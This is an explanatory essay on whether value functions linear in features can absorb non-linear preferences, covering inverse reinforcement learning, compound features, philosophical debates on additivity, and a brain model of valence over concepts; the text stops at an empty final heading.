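# Linear value functions over features: can non-linear preferences be absorbed into complex features?

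## What does it mean for a value function to be linear in features?

A value function is a rule that gives every situation, plan or thought a number, with higher numbers for the ones that a person, animal or machine prefers. Write x for the thing under evaluation and V(x) for its number. Researchers who model learned preferences often assume that V has a very simple shape. They list some measurable properties of x, which they call features, multiply each one by a fixed number, its weight, and add up the results:

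V(x) = W·F(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Here F(x) is the list of feature values, W is the list of weights, and the dot means to multiply each feature value by its weight and add the results. A value function of this form is linear in features.

A linear value function looks too simple for real preferences. A long commute matters far more to someone who travels to an office every day than to someone who goes once a month, and a sum of separate contributions for "length of commute" and "office days" can't represent that interaction. The usual defence is to add a more complicated feature, such as "minutes of commuting per month", so that a sum works again. Whether that defence succeeds depends partly on what the formula is for, and researchers use it for several purposes.

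### A flat with two features

Suppose a buyer judges flats by floor area in square metres, with a weight of 0.1, and by commute in minutes, with a weight of −0.05 because a longer commute lowers the value. A 60 m² flat with a 30-minute commute scores 0.1 × 60 − 0.05 × 30 = 4.5. A 50 m² flat with a 10-minute commute scores 0.1 × 50 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.5, so the buyer is indifferent between the two.

Losing 10 m² lowers a flat's value to this buyer by one point, and saving 20 minutes of commuting raises it by one point. Because the weights are fixed, giving up 10 m² to save 20 minutes leaves the value unchanged whether the flat starts at 200 m² or 25 m², whether the commute falls from 90 minutes to 70 or from 20 to zero, and whatever the flat's other features are. On a chart of area against commute, flats of equal value lie on straight, parallel lines.

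Only the ratio of the weights, two minutes per square metre, affects which flat the buyer picks. Weights of 1 and −0.5 would make every score ten times as large without changing the ranking. Shi and Knox (2026) use the general form of this fact in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. Because scale does not matter, someone setting n weights has to find only n − 1 numbers.

Real buyers' preferences often don't fit this pattern because features interact, meaning that the effect of one feature on value depends on the level of another. Suppose flats above 55 m² have room for a desk, and the buyer would then work mostly from home. Each extra minute of commuting might lower value by 0.05 points in a smaller flat and by 0.01 in a larger one. No fixed pair of weights on area and commute can reproduce this. A value function can also be non-linear without any interaction. If going from 20 to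 30 m² adds more value than going from 120 to 130 m², whatever the commute, then value is non-linear in area, but area and commute still contribute separately.

### Linear in the features, not in the situation

In the example, x is the flat itself, including its address, walls and neighbours. The 30-minute commute has to be worked out from the address, the workplace and a timetable. If the flat were a hundred metres away, across a river with no bridge, the commute could be a quarter of an hour longer. V can therefore be a very irregular function of x while still being a weighted sum of the features F(x).

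A standard exercise from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, shows this. In McGill University's lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, an agent starts in the middle of a row of 1,000 numbered states and jumps randomly left or right until it runs off one end. It receives a reward of −1 at the left end and +1 at the right. The slides divide the row into ten blocks of 100 states and define ten features, each equal to 1 inside its own block and 0 elsewhere. The learned value is a weighted sum of these features. Plotted against the state's number, it is a staircase, flat within each block with a step at each boundary.

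A feature can also contain an interaction. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a grid game with monsters, prizes and a repair station, in which a program learns the value of each possible move as a weighted sum of features. One feature marks moves that would probably lead to a place where a monster could appear. Another marks the same moves, but only when the agent is already damaged. A risky move therefore changes the estimate by the first weight if the agent is undamaged, and by the sum of both weights if it is damaged. The effect of risk now depends on damage, but V is still linear in F. Thinking of the second feature requires knowledge of the game, and the textbook describes the choice of features as "non-trivial".

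### Two other kinds of linearity

Reinforcement learning also sums rewards over time, and this sum is easy to confuse with the sum over features. A reward is the number an agent receives at one step. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the value of a state as the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. This is narrower than the sense of "value function" introduced above, which covers any rule for scoring situations, plans or thoughts.

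Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the two sums side by side. They assume that the reward in a state s is linear in features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ is their symbol for the list of features. Under a policy π the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With E for the average over chance events, the value of the policy is

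E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …] = w·E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …] = w·μ(π)

The left-hand side adds up rewards over time, which works for any reward function. The next step requires a reward that is linear in features, with the same weights at every moment, so that the weights can move outside the sum. This leaves μ(π), a list of discounted totals, one per feature. For a driver, the list might record how much colliding and how much middle-lane driving a policy leads to. Linearity in features and additivity over time can fail separately. For example, a tenant might score each month of a lease by a weighted sum of features, then judge the whole lease by its worst month. The monthly scores are linear in features, but the overall judgment is not additive over time.

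Linearity in features is also different from valuing twice as much of a good twice as highly. If the feature is the square root of floor area, 100 m² contributes only twice as much as 25 m², but the value function is still a weighted sum of its features. Conversely, if a buyer's value is area multiplied by a daylight score, doubling the area doubles the value at any daylight score, but no weighted sum of area and daylight matches this value, because the effect of each depends on the other.

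### Three uses of the same formula

V(x) = W·F(x) can be a claim about a person's preferences, in which case the person's choices can refute it. For example, if a buyer accepts a commute 20 minutes longer in exchange for an extra 10 m² when the flat is large, but refuses the same trade when it is small, the buyer's preferences are not linear in area and commute time.

Linearity can also be a claim about the value estimate that a brain or an AI agent has learned. The claim is then that one part of the system represents the features and a later part computes their weighted sum. Evidence has to come from inside the system, or from the particular mistakes that such a summing stage would produce. This claim can be true of a person even if their preferences are not linear in the same features. For example, a buyer's first impression of a flat might be close to a weighted sum of its features, while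 their ranking of flats after a weekend's thought depends on many interactions between features.

In technical work, the formula is most often a designer's choice of model class. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) adopts a linear model to handle large and continuous sets of states, and calls it a "simple but strong structural assumption". *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) introduces linear rewards as a "popular modeling assumption". Both phrases describe a modeling choice rather than anyone's mind. A designer may reasonably keep a model that is false in detail if the resulting system works, so a working system is weak evidence that the people it learned from have linear preferences.

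### The convention in inverse reinforcement learning

The three uses are easiest to confuse in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour the reward it seems to pursue. The founding paper, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), used one formula for two purposes. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for building an agent that behaves well in some domain.

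For a small, finite set of states, Ng and Russell could look for a table with one reward per state. For a potentially infinite set, they approximated the reward by a linear function of features. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Jordan Alexander (2018) gives the example of storing a car's average speed instead of its location at every time step. Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that remains in the field. One such function is zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal. They therefore picked a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. With the linear form, that search becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

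Abbeel and Ng turned to highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes, the distance to pedestrians and more, and the two authors, though competent drivers, did not believe that they could write down the right weights. Their method recovers good behaviour from demonstrations:

1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature totals μ.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
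3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible under those weights, and compute its feature totals.
4. Repeat until the margin falls below a small number ε.

A suitable random mixture of the resulting policies has feature totals within ε of the expert's. Since value is w·μ, the mixture's value is also within ε of the expert's under any weights of limited size, including the unknown true ones. The method does not need to find the true weights for this guarantee to hold, and it generally does not find them, so a program can imitate a driver well even when the weights it infers are wrong about what the driver cares about.

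They also considered a true reward that is not exactly linear and differs from the best weighted sum by some error in each state. The gap between the learned policy's performance and the expert's then grows at most in proportion to the largest error. This bound is reassuring when every error is small, but much less useful when the features omit a strong interaction, because a large error in a few rare states is enough to make it loose.

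Others adopted this convention. Arora and Doshi's survey describes a well-known project that learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. *Goal completion*, a post on AI control, uses Abbeel and Ng's set-up almost unchanged. The source of the features has changed, however. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows them to be either terms designed by a person or pretrained representations, which are the internal outputs of a network that has already learned from other data. Other researchers drop the linear form and represent the reward with a neural network.

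### Why the assumption is popular

A linear model needs only one weight per feature. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid, which has 16,384 states. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each region one feature, so they had 64 weights to learn instead of 16,384 separate rewards.

When a person has chosen the features, the weights are also readable. For example, a buyer can inspect and dispute a weight of −0.05 on commuting minutes. This advantage shrinks when the features are the outputs of a network and nobody can say what each one measures.

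Linearity also makes the mathematics easier. According to the McGill slides, the usual measure of error for a linear value estimate has a single minimum, so a learning program that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a local one. Shi and Knox use the fact that each choice between two options rules out all the weights on one side of a straight cut through the space of possible weights. Suppose the buyer prefers a flat of 60 m² with a 10-minute commute to one of 70 m² with a 40-minute commute. A square metre is then worth less than three minutes to the buyer. If the buyer switches to the larger flat when its commute is shortened to 25 minutes, a square metre is worth more than one and a half minutes. With well-chosen questions, the number needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. All of this relies on linearity, since otherwise we could infer little from these answers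 about how much the buyer values a minute in other flats.

Bergerault and colleagues prove a similar result for games in which a leader, such as a ranger patrol, has to infer the reward of a follower, such as a poacher, who responds to it. With d features and K observed rounds, the leader's loss from relying on the inferred reward is at most of order d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. If the number of features doubles, the leader needs about four times as many rounds to keep the same bound. They also note that any reward function in such a game is linear if every pair of actions has its own feature. With 20 actions for one player and 30 for the other, that takes 600 features, each with its own weight, so the linear model is no smaller than a table listing the reward for every pair.

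## How can a non-linear value function be rewritten as a linear one, and what does that prove?

A weighted sum of area and commute cannot represent the preferences of the flat buyer who minds commuting less when there is room for a desk. A defender of linear value functions can add a third feature, equal to the commute in minutes if the flat is above 55 m² and 0 otherwise, and give it a weight of +0.04. Each minute then lowers V by 0.05 points in a smaller flat and by 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 points in a larger one, and V is a weighted sum again. This is absorption, which means rewriting a non-linear value function as a linear one by adding compound or transformed features. Some version of it works for every value function, which makes the defence hard to refute but also raises the question of whether calling a value function linear claims anything about it.

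### How absorption works

The shortest method uses V itself as the only feature. If f₁(x) = V(x) and its weight is 1, then V(x) = 1 × f₁(x), which is a weighted sum with one term. This proves that every value function is linear in some feature, but we learn nothing new about a person's preferences from it.

Another method gives every situation its own feature. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) for reinforcement learning with discrete states and actions. A designer creates one feature for each combination of a state, an action and the next state. The feature equals 1 for that combination and 0 for all others, and its weight is the reward for that combination, so a linear model can represent any reward function.

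The drawback is that the model can't generalise. If it learns that one combination is bad, only one weight changes. Knox and colleagues warn that in a complex task the program will usually need more training data, and that what it learns won't carry over to another task in which, for example, bumping into the same type of object has the same reward. Alan Fern likewise says in *RL for Large State Spaces*, a set of lecture slides from Oregon State University, that using one feature per state gives a perfect fit but requires far too many features and doesn't generalise.

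A method that uses fewer features is to multiply existing ones together. Suppose each feature is coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, and someone values a pair of shoes at 1 but a left shoe alone, a right shoe alone, or no shoes at 0. A linear function of "left shoe" and "right shoe" can't fit these values, because each shoe's weight would have to be 0, which would make the pair worth 0 too. The product x_L·x_R equals 1 only when both shoes are present. With a weight of 1 on this product, the value function is V = x_L·x_R, which is linear in the product.

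The same trick works for any number n of yes/no features:

V(x) = Σ_S w_S Π_{i∈S} x_i

The sum runs over every subset S of the features, and Π means to multiply together all the features in S. The empty subset contributes a constant. Write V(T) for the value of the situation in which the features in T are present and all others are absent, and |S| for the number of features in S. The weights are then

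w_S = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} V(T)

The weight for S is the value of having everything in S, minus the values with one feature removed, plus the values with two removed, and so on. For the shoes, w_LR = V(LR) − V(L) − V(R) + V(none) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The weight on a product therefore measures what the combination adds beyond its parts.

This always fits because the weights can be set in order, starting with the smallest groups of features. The constant gives the right value when no feature is present. The weight on each single feature then corrects the value when only that feature is present, the weight on each pair corrects the remaining error when only those two are present, and so on for larger groups. Later weights don't change the values already fitted, because a product is 0 whenever any of its features is missing. With ten features there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations and as many weights,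 so the formula is more compact than a table of values only if most of the weights are zero.

Non-linear preferences can also be absorbed by transforming a feature instead of combining several. In Fern's example, an agent moves up, down, left or right on an empty grid whose coordinates x and y run from 0 to 6. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 at the goal. With the goal at (0, 0), the value of a square is V = 10 − x − y, because x + y is the number of steps to the goal. This is linear in x and y, with 10 as the weight on a feature that always equals 1.

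Fern then moves the goal to the middle, at (3, 3). Along the row y = 3, value climbs from 7 at one edge to 10 at the goal and falls back to 7 at the other edge, which a straight line cannot fit. The weighted sum of x and y with the smallest squared error gives every square the same value, about 6.6, so an agent relying on it could not tell which way to go. Fern fixes this by adding a feature, z = |3 − x| + |3 − y|, the number of steps to the new goal. With weights of 0 on x and y and −1 on z, V = 10 − z, which is exact on every square.

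The remedy works because z = 10 − V, so algebraically it is no better than using V as the only feature. But someone who knows the map and the position of the goal can work out z by counting squares, without having learned the value of any square. If the goal moves again, to (5, 1), "steps to the goal" is still the right feature, although the old formula for z no longer works.

### Interactions as a sign of a missing feature

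Wolfgang Schwarz's *Is value additive?* makes the best case that absorption is more than a trick. He holds that the value of a thing is the sum of the values of those features that someone cares about for their own sake. When the sum doesn't fit, he concludes that the list of features is incomplete. For example, he likes riding his bike and listening to music, but he dislikes doing both at once because, he says, he can't focus on either. He also cares about focus, and adding it to the list makes the sum fit. Philosophers often credit Kant with the view that happiness is good in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one. Schwarz handles this view the same way, with something like getting what one deserves as the missing feature.

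"Focus" is a better feature than "bike and music together", although either would make the sum correct. If focus is what matters, Schwarz should also dislike cycling during a difficult phone call, and he might enjoy music on a route so easy that it needs no attention. The product of the bike and music features predicts neither. An interaction between two features can therefore be a useful clue that they jointly affect something else, which may also matter in other situations.

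Schwarz calls additivity a "regulative structural constraint", a rule for how to think about value rather than a hypothesis that evidence could refute. If he finds no better feature, he is prepared to treat the complete situation as the only thing that has value, which is the V-as-only-feature method again.

He thinks the key constraint is separability, which means that replacing some components of a situation with others should change its value in the same direction, whatever the remaining components are. If swapping unhappiness for happiness sometimes makes things better and sometimes worse, the components are wrong. Given some technical conditions, separability guarantees that there is a scale on which the values of the components add up. For example, a buyer might value a flat at its area multiplied by its daylight score. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, log(area) + log(daylight).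 The flats keep the same ranking as long as both numbers are positive, but the gaps between their scores change.

One of the technical conditions is a kind of continuity, and a commenter on Schwarz's post describes a case where it fails. Suppose the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people. Varying happiness may then produce values in two ranges with a gap between them. Schwarz agrees that this could happen, but suspects that filling the gap with further imaginable cases would solve the problem.

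### Why unrestricted features make the claim empty

Absorption proves that for every V there is some F in which V is linear, but not that V is linear in features anyone has named or that a brain or a network uses. If F may contain anything, "this person's values are linear in features" is compatible with every value function, so no choice the person makes could count against it. For example, if a buyer trades area against commuting at different rates in large and small flats, their values aren't linear in those two features, but someone defending the claim can always add another feature to make them linear.

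All the content is then in F. Two situations with identical feature values get the same score under any weights, so the choice of features determines which differences can affect the score.

A small grid shows how much this can matter. An agent starts at (0, 0) and has to go left or right, then pick one of two squares on that side and stay there, collecting that square's reward. The squares on the left, at (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), both carry a triangle. On the right, (1, 0) carries a circle and (1, 1) carries a star. Some arguments in AI safety about whether most goals would lead an agent to keep more options open rely on a kind of counting. In this grid, that means shuffling a set of weights among the features in every possible way and counting how often the agent goes right.

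If each square has its own feature, the agent goes right in exactly half of the shuffles of any four different weights, because the highest weight lands on each square equally often. If each shape has its own feature, the share rises to two-thirds, because two of the three shapes are on the right. If the features are the two coordinates, the share is not fixed. The agent always goes left when both weights are negative and always goes right when both are positive. When one is positive and the other negative, the direction also depends on their sizes. The reward is linear in the features in all three cases, so we can't tell from linearity alone whether the agent has any general tendency to go right.

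In philosophy, Aronowitz (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about people. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that what people value lies partly in how they divide up the possibilities, and not only in the reward they attach to outcomes. Aronowitz imagines Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes that separating meat and dairy matters, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?" If she had asked "spicy or non-spicy?", she might have eaten something else.

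Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, and he buys double-pane because single-pane windows are on average slightly worse for birds. A visible coating matters more, since it makes glass much safer for birds. Hamza knows this but doesn't consider coating when he sorts the windows, so he ends up with worse windows by his own standard. His F has a feature for panes but none for coating, and no weight on birds can make up for the missing feature.

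One reply is that the divisions merely reflect values held elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for robots whose designer works out the features from the goal, but not for people, whose divisions come partly from other sources. In her example, a robot that trims the hedges of a maze needs to represent their length and height, while a robot that has to find the exit can manage with a simple floor plan. The reward alone contains each robot's values. For people, she cites an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018), who showed videos to French and German speakers and asked them to press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion.

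This is good evidence that people's divisions don't simply follow from what they currently want, but weaker evidence that Masha's old divisions are part of what she values. Aronowitz says she could not identify any attempt to test whether past values survive in this way, and Hamza could just as well be someone who values birds and thinks carelessly about windows. Either way, the weights alone don't predict which windows he buys.

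### Restricting the features

Linearity becomes a substantive claim again once the features F are determined by something other than the need to make the value function linear. The simplest way to do this is to fix the features before looking at the choices, as Knox and colleagues did in an experiment on how people judge behaviour. Participants compared pairs of short clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid, with coins to collect and roadblocks and sheep to avoid. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

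They described each clip by three numbers: the best total reward obtainable from the starting position, the reward collected during the clip, and the best total reward obtainable from the end position. Each of two rival hypotheses then corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers. If people look only at the reward collected, the weights are 0, 1 and 0. If people judge how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving, which Knox and colleagues call regret, the weights are −1, 1 and 1. On choices held back for testing, the error was 0.620 for collected reward and 0.573 for regret, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A model whose weights were fitted to the data had a lower error, 0.548. Scaled so that the largest was 1, its weights were −0.53, 1.0 and 0.94, so people gave the starting position about half the weight that regret requires.

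These features are complicated, since computing the best reward obtainable from a position requires solving the whole delivery task from there. The experiment could still use them to distinguish between the hypotheses, because nobody could change the features after seeing the answers. It is weaker evidence about linearity itself, because none of the models compared included products of the three numbers.

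Limiting the number of features also makes the claim more informative. With ten yes/no features, a constant and no products, eleven numbers must account for the values of 1,024 situations, which is a very strong prediction. Allowing products of two features adds 45 numbers, for a total of 56, and makes the prediction weaker but still substantial. It is therefore better to ask how many products a person's preferences require than whether they are linear in some set of features.

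Non-linear preferences sometimes cannot be absorbed when only a few features are allowed. Suppose two yes/no features vary independently, so that all four combinations occur. If value is a constant plus a weighted sum of the two features, then the value of having both plus the value of having neither must equal the value of having only the first plus the value of having only the second. The four values must therefore split into two pairs with equal totals.

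Suppose Kant's four cases have the values 3 for a happy virtuous person, 2 for an unhappy virtuous person, 1 for an unhappy vicious person and 0 for a happy vicious person. These values form two pairs with equal sums, 3 + 0 = 2 + 1, so two features are enough to make value linear, virtue with a weight of 2 and getting what one deserves with a weight of 1. The shoes have the values 1, 0, 0 and 0, which can't form two pairs with equal sums, so no relabelling of those four situations by two independent features can make their value linear. A defender of linearity has to add a third feature, or drop "left" and "right" and keep only "pair".

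Investigators can also require the same features and weights to work in new situations. Fern describes a program for the strategy game Wargus that learned to choose which enemy each of its units should attack. It estimated value as a weighted sum of features such as the enemy's health, the walking distance to it, and the number of friendly units already attacking it. The program learned its weights in battles of five against five, and it played very well from the start when Fern's group reused those weights for battles of ten against ten. A model with one feature per state would have had no weights for the larger battles.

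We can further restrict F to features that the agent's world model, the part that represents and predicts the world, would compute anyway. "Steps to the goal" qualifies because an agent needs it to plan a route. The proposal that brains value things linearly over learned concepts depends on this kind of restriction.

Knox and colleagues suggest two ways of getting features from a neural network when the designed ones fail, and only the first comes close to meeting this condition. In the first, a designer trains a network mainly on predictive tasks, such as predicting the next state or the time between two states, and uses its internal outputs as features. In the second, the designer trains a network to predict the reward and takes the features from its second-to-last layer. This training produces features whose weighted sum fits the reward, so it is unsurprising that the reward is linear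 in them.

The same problem arises with people's concepts. Some, like "bargain" or "dump", are already evaluative, so we would expect a flat's value to a buyer to be roughly linear in how much of a bargain the buyer thinks it is. If Aronowitz is right about Masha, even descriptive concepts like "meat" and "dairy" can reflect old values. A person's world model is therefore probably not a source of features fully independent of their values, although limiting features to those in the world model still rules out many.

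### The same dispute in ethics

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar move for decades. James Rachels compared two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones arrives to find his cousin already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, in medicine or anywhere else.

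Kagan (1988) challenged that inference in *The additive fallacy*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, he argued that it needs the hidden premise that if a factor matters morally, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. That premise assumes that the moral status of an act is a sum of separate contributions.

The objection can be stated using the product formula. Let k be 1 for killing and 0 for letting die, and let e be 1 in cases of euthanasia and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the wrongness of an act is w_k·k + w_ke·k·e, plus terms that don't involve k. In the drowning cases e is 0, so if Smith is no worse than Jones, then w_k = 0, but w_ke could still have any value. Someone who wants to keep additivity can count "killing in a case of euthanasia" as a separate factor, but then the drowning cases are no longer evidence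 about euthanasia. Knox and colleagues' warning about generalisation describes the same problem. Once each context may have its own feature, evidence from one context is no longer evidence about the others.

In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling (2021) gives each factor a value of 1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't, and one ought to act if the weighted sum is high enough. In one case, two switches control a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth. The bomb goes off if exactly one of two villains reaches a switch, since two flips cancel out. The sum must be negative when both villains reach a switch, so w₁ + w₂ < 0, and also when neither does, so −w₁ − w₂ < 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. If the factors are coded as 1 and 0 instead, the product formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ handles the case, since it equals 1 when exactly one villain reaches a switch and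 0 otherwise. But Keeling requires factors to be logically independent, and the product x₁x₂ can't be independent of x₁ and x₂.

Defenders of additivity therefore answer in Schwarz's way. They say the reason to panic was a single factor, that the bomb would go off, and not that a villain got past the guards. Keeling grants that this reply is not obviously ad hoc.

He raises a harder problem using two kinds of case: those in which one ought to act if at least one of two factors holds, and those in which one ought to act only if both do. When exactly one factor holds, the sum is either w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁. The "at least one" cases seem to require both sums to be positive, and the "only if both" cases seem to require both to be negative, but neither is possible because the sums are opposites. Both sums could instead be zero, with a rule for breaking ties, but any single rule gives the wrong answer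 in one of the two kinds of case. Adding a feature that always equals 1 would give the right sums if its weight could be positive in the "at least one" cases and negative in the "only if both" cases. But Keeling argues that no plausible modification of the model avoids the dilemma.

John Broome's version of the dispute is about how to describe outcomes. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Broome's character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences form a circle. The circle disappears if "staying at home" counts as two outcomes, one in which he has turned down Rome and one in which he has turned down mountaineering. From best to worst, his ranking is then home instead of Rome, Rome,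 mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

But the same trick would make any circular preferences consistent. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović criticises attempts to save requirements of rationality by redescribing outcomes, and credits Broome with the point that this can leave the requirements vacuous. Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if the difference between them justifies a preference. For example, Maurice may think it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If that justifies a preference, staying at home with that option is a different outcome from staying at home without it. If the only difference were that one offer had come on a Tuesday, they would count as the same outcome.

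In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome used this to argue against the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, since whether preferences are coherent now depends on which differences justify them. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends that view by replying that standard decision theory already assumes the representation of a decision problem captures everything relevant.

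Applied to features, Broome's rule would allow "a pair of shoes", because people can walk in a pair, and would forbid a feature invented to explain away one awkward choice. Because the rule is about good reasons, it suits claims about what people ought to prefer better than claims about how a brain or a network computes value. For example, a shopper may respond reliably to prices that end in 99. The ending hardly justifies a preference, but an accurate model of the shopper still needs a feature for it.

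## Why might learned valuation in the brain be linear over concepts?

The features in a linear value function could be the concepts a person already thinks with, rather than features chosen so that a linear sum fits the person's preferences. Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI alignment researcher, proposes a model of this kind in *Valence & Normativity*, the second post in a series on how brains evaluate thoughts. He suggests that a thought consists of many smaller pieces, each with its own value, and that the value of the whole thought is roughly a weighted average of these values.

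He calls the value of a thought its valence. The opening post of the series, *Introduction*, describes someone who suddenly thinks "I could open the window right now". If the thought's valence is positive, it stays and may lead the person to open the window. If its valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and another replaces it.

The x in V(x) is therefore a thought, not a situation, and one situation can give rise to many thoughts. In Byrnes's example, going to the gym has positive valence when someone thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and negative valence when the same person thinks of a loud, cold, smelly room. These are snap judgements, and the person can keep thinking. Each further thought has its own valence, so their considered preferences could be far from linear even if the valence of every thought were exactly linear.

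### The teddy bear

Suppose someone imagines a teddy bear on their bed. According to Byrnes, the valence of this thought combines the valences of "this particular teddy bear", "teddy bears in general", "thing on my bed", "fuzzy things" and so on. How much each one counts depends on what the person is paying attention to. Write aᵢ for the share of attention that goes to concept i, and vᵢ for the valence of that concept:

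valence of the thought ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

This is V(x) = W·F(x), with the shares of attention as the features and the concepts' valences as the weights.

For example, suppose the four concepts have valences of +4, +1, −2 and +1, because the person loves this bear but hates clutter on the bed. If half of their attention is on this bear and the other shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the valence is 2 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.9. When they change the sheets, most of their attention may go to "thing on my bed". With shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the valence is 0.4 + 0.1 − 1.4 + 0.1 = −0.8.

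Byrnes describes valence both as additive and as a weighted average, which differ slightly. An extra pleasant piece always raises a sum, but it can lower an average by taking attention away from something better.

The concepts in this example also overlap, since this bear is a teddy bear and teddy bears are fuzzy. The overlap is useful because the specific concept can capture whatever is special about one bear, such as who gave it to the person, while the general concepts provide a valence for bears the person has never seen.

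### Concepts as rules of thumb

Byrnes argues that all valence ultimately comes from innate drives, which are genetically specified circuits. Some make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and there are probably hundreds more. At any given moment, a thought's valence either comes from an innate drive responding to it right then, as when a hungry person starts on a good meal, or is a guess that the brain has learned from the valences of earlier thoughts.

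The guess follows a few simple patterns. A thought that has always had a certain valence will probably have it again. If opening Twitter often leads straight to a "like" notification, the valence of opening Twitter moves towards that of the notification. The same happens when one thought often leads to another, even if nothing changes outside the person's head.

A concept's valence then works as a learned rule of thumb. Someone who likes the moon has learned to raise the valence of any thought in which the concept "moon" is active, so both looking at the moon and visiting it seem attractive. Byrnes says that the valence of a broad concept like "capitalism" amounts to the rule that the more a plan or possible future involves capitalism, the more likely the person is to want it, rather than a judgement about anything in particular.

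He mentions a friend who mostly agrees with him on specific questions of economic policy, although "capitalism" has strongly negative valence for the friend and positive valence for him. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and the two disagreements mostly cancel out. In the formula, their weights and features both differ, but the totals are about the same. We therefore can't infer much about someone's choices from their feelings about a concept until we know what they apply it to.

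"Religion" is a harder case, since it covers both ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed trinket that Byrnes bought in a Vatican gift shop. People who assign a single strong valence to all of it will misjudge some cases. They can accept the misjudgements, or they can keep the valence by deciding that the exceptions are "not really religion". The second option is a form of absorption, because people change their own feature to keep its weight. Byrnes thinks this can harm clear thinking, since people also need concepts that describe the world regardless of how they feel about it.

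However, he doesn't recommend giving up such rules, because the brain needs some way to assess new plans. This need is also a good reason to expect something like a sum. Someone who has never considered renting a canal boat with their sister in March already has concepts for boats, their sister and March weather, and adding up the valences of these concepts gives an immediate answer. If the brain instead stored a separate value for each complete thought, it would have no value for this plan.

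Another reason valuation might be linear comes from Byrnes's wider model of the brain, in which the cortex learns the world model and produces thoughts, while the striatum, a region beneath it, learns to predict their valence. The striatum can use any activity in the cortex as input. If the cortex has already recognised a remark as an insult, it has done the hard part of the computation, and the striatum needs only a weight for "insult". This makes a simple sum plausible, but it doesn't show that the striatum computes one. A more elaborate predictor could take the same input and also learn values for combinations of concepts.

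### Liking the thought of fighting what you dislike

Byrnes raises an obvious counterexample to the linear model himself. For a pro-Israel reader, the concept "Hamas" has negative valence, and thinking "I will fight against Hamas" activates that concept. Under the linear model, the more the reader dislikes Hamas, the less they should like the thought of fighting it, but in reality they like that thought more.

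Giving "fighting" a large positive valence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every piece gets equal attention, and "fighting" contributes +5, a hated enemy −3 and a close friend +3. The thought of fighting the enemy then has a valence of +2, and the thought of fighting the friend +8.

Byrnes points out that there are endless such cases. Someone who dislikes X tends to like the thoughts "X is about to end", "X is false" and "I'm opposed to X", while someone who likes X tends to dislike them. The same is true of the thought that a group they hate is really keen on X.

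These cases are difficult because a sum over concepts ignores how the concepts fit together. "The war is ending and the holiday is starting" contains the same concepts as "the holiday is ending and the war is starting". If each concept gets the same share of attention in both thoughts, any weighted sum over those concepts gives the two thoughts the same valence.

Compound features can fix this, but they need many weights. Suppose a headache has a valence of −3 and one that is about to end has a valence of +3. Let h be 1 if the thought involves a headache, and e be 1 if the thing is about to end. Then V = −3h + 6he, so the compound's weight is −2 times the headache's. If a toothache has a valence of −8, "toothache about to end" needs a weight of +16 by the same reasoning. Each thing that could end needs its own compound, and so does each thing that could be false or that someone could oppose.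 People can also nest these constructions, as in "the rumour that the strike is about to end is false".

### More complex concepts

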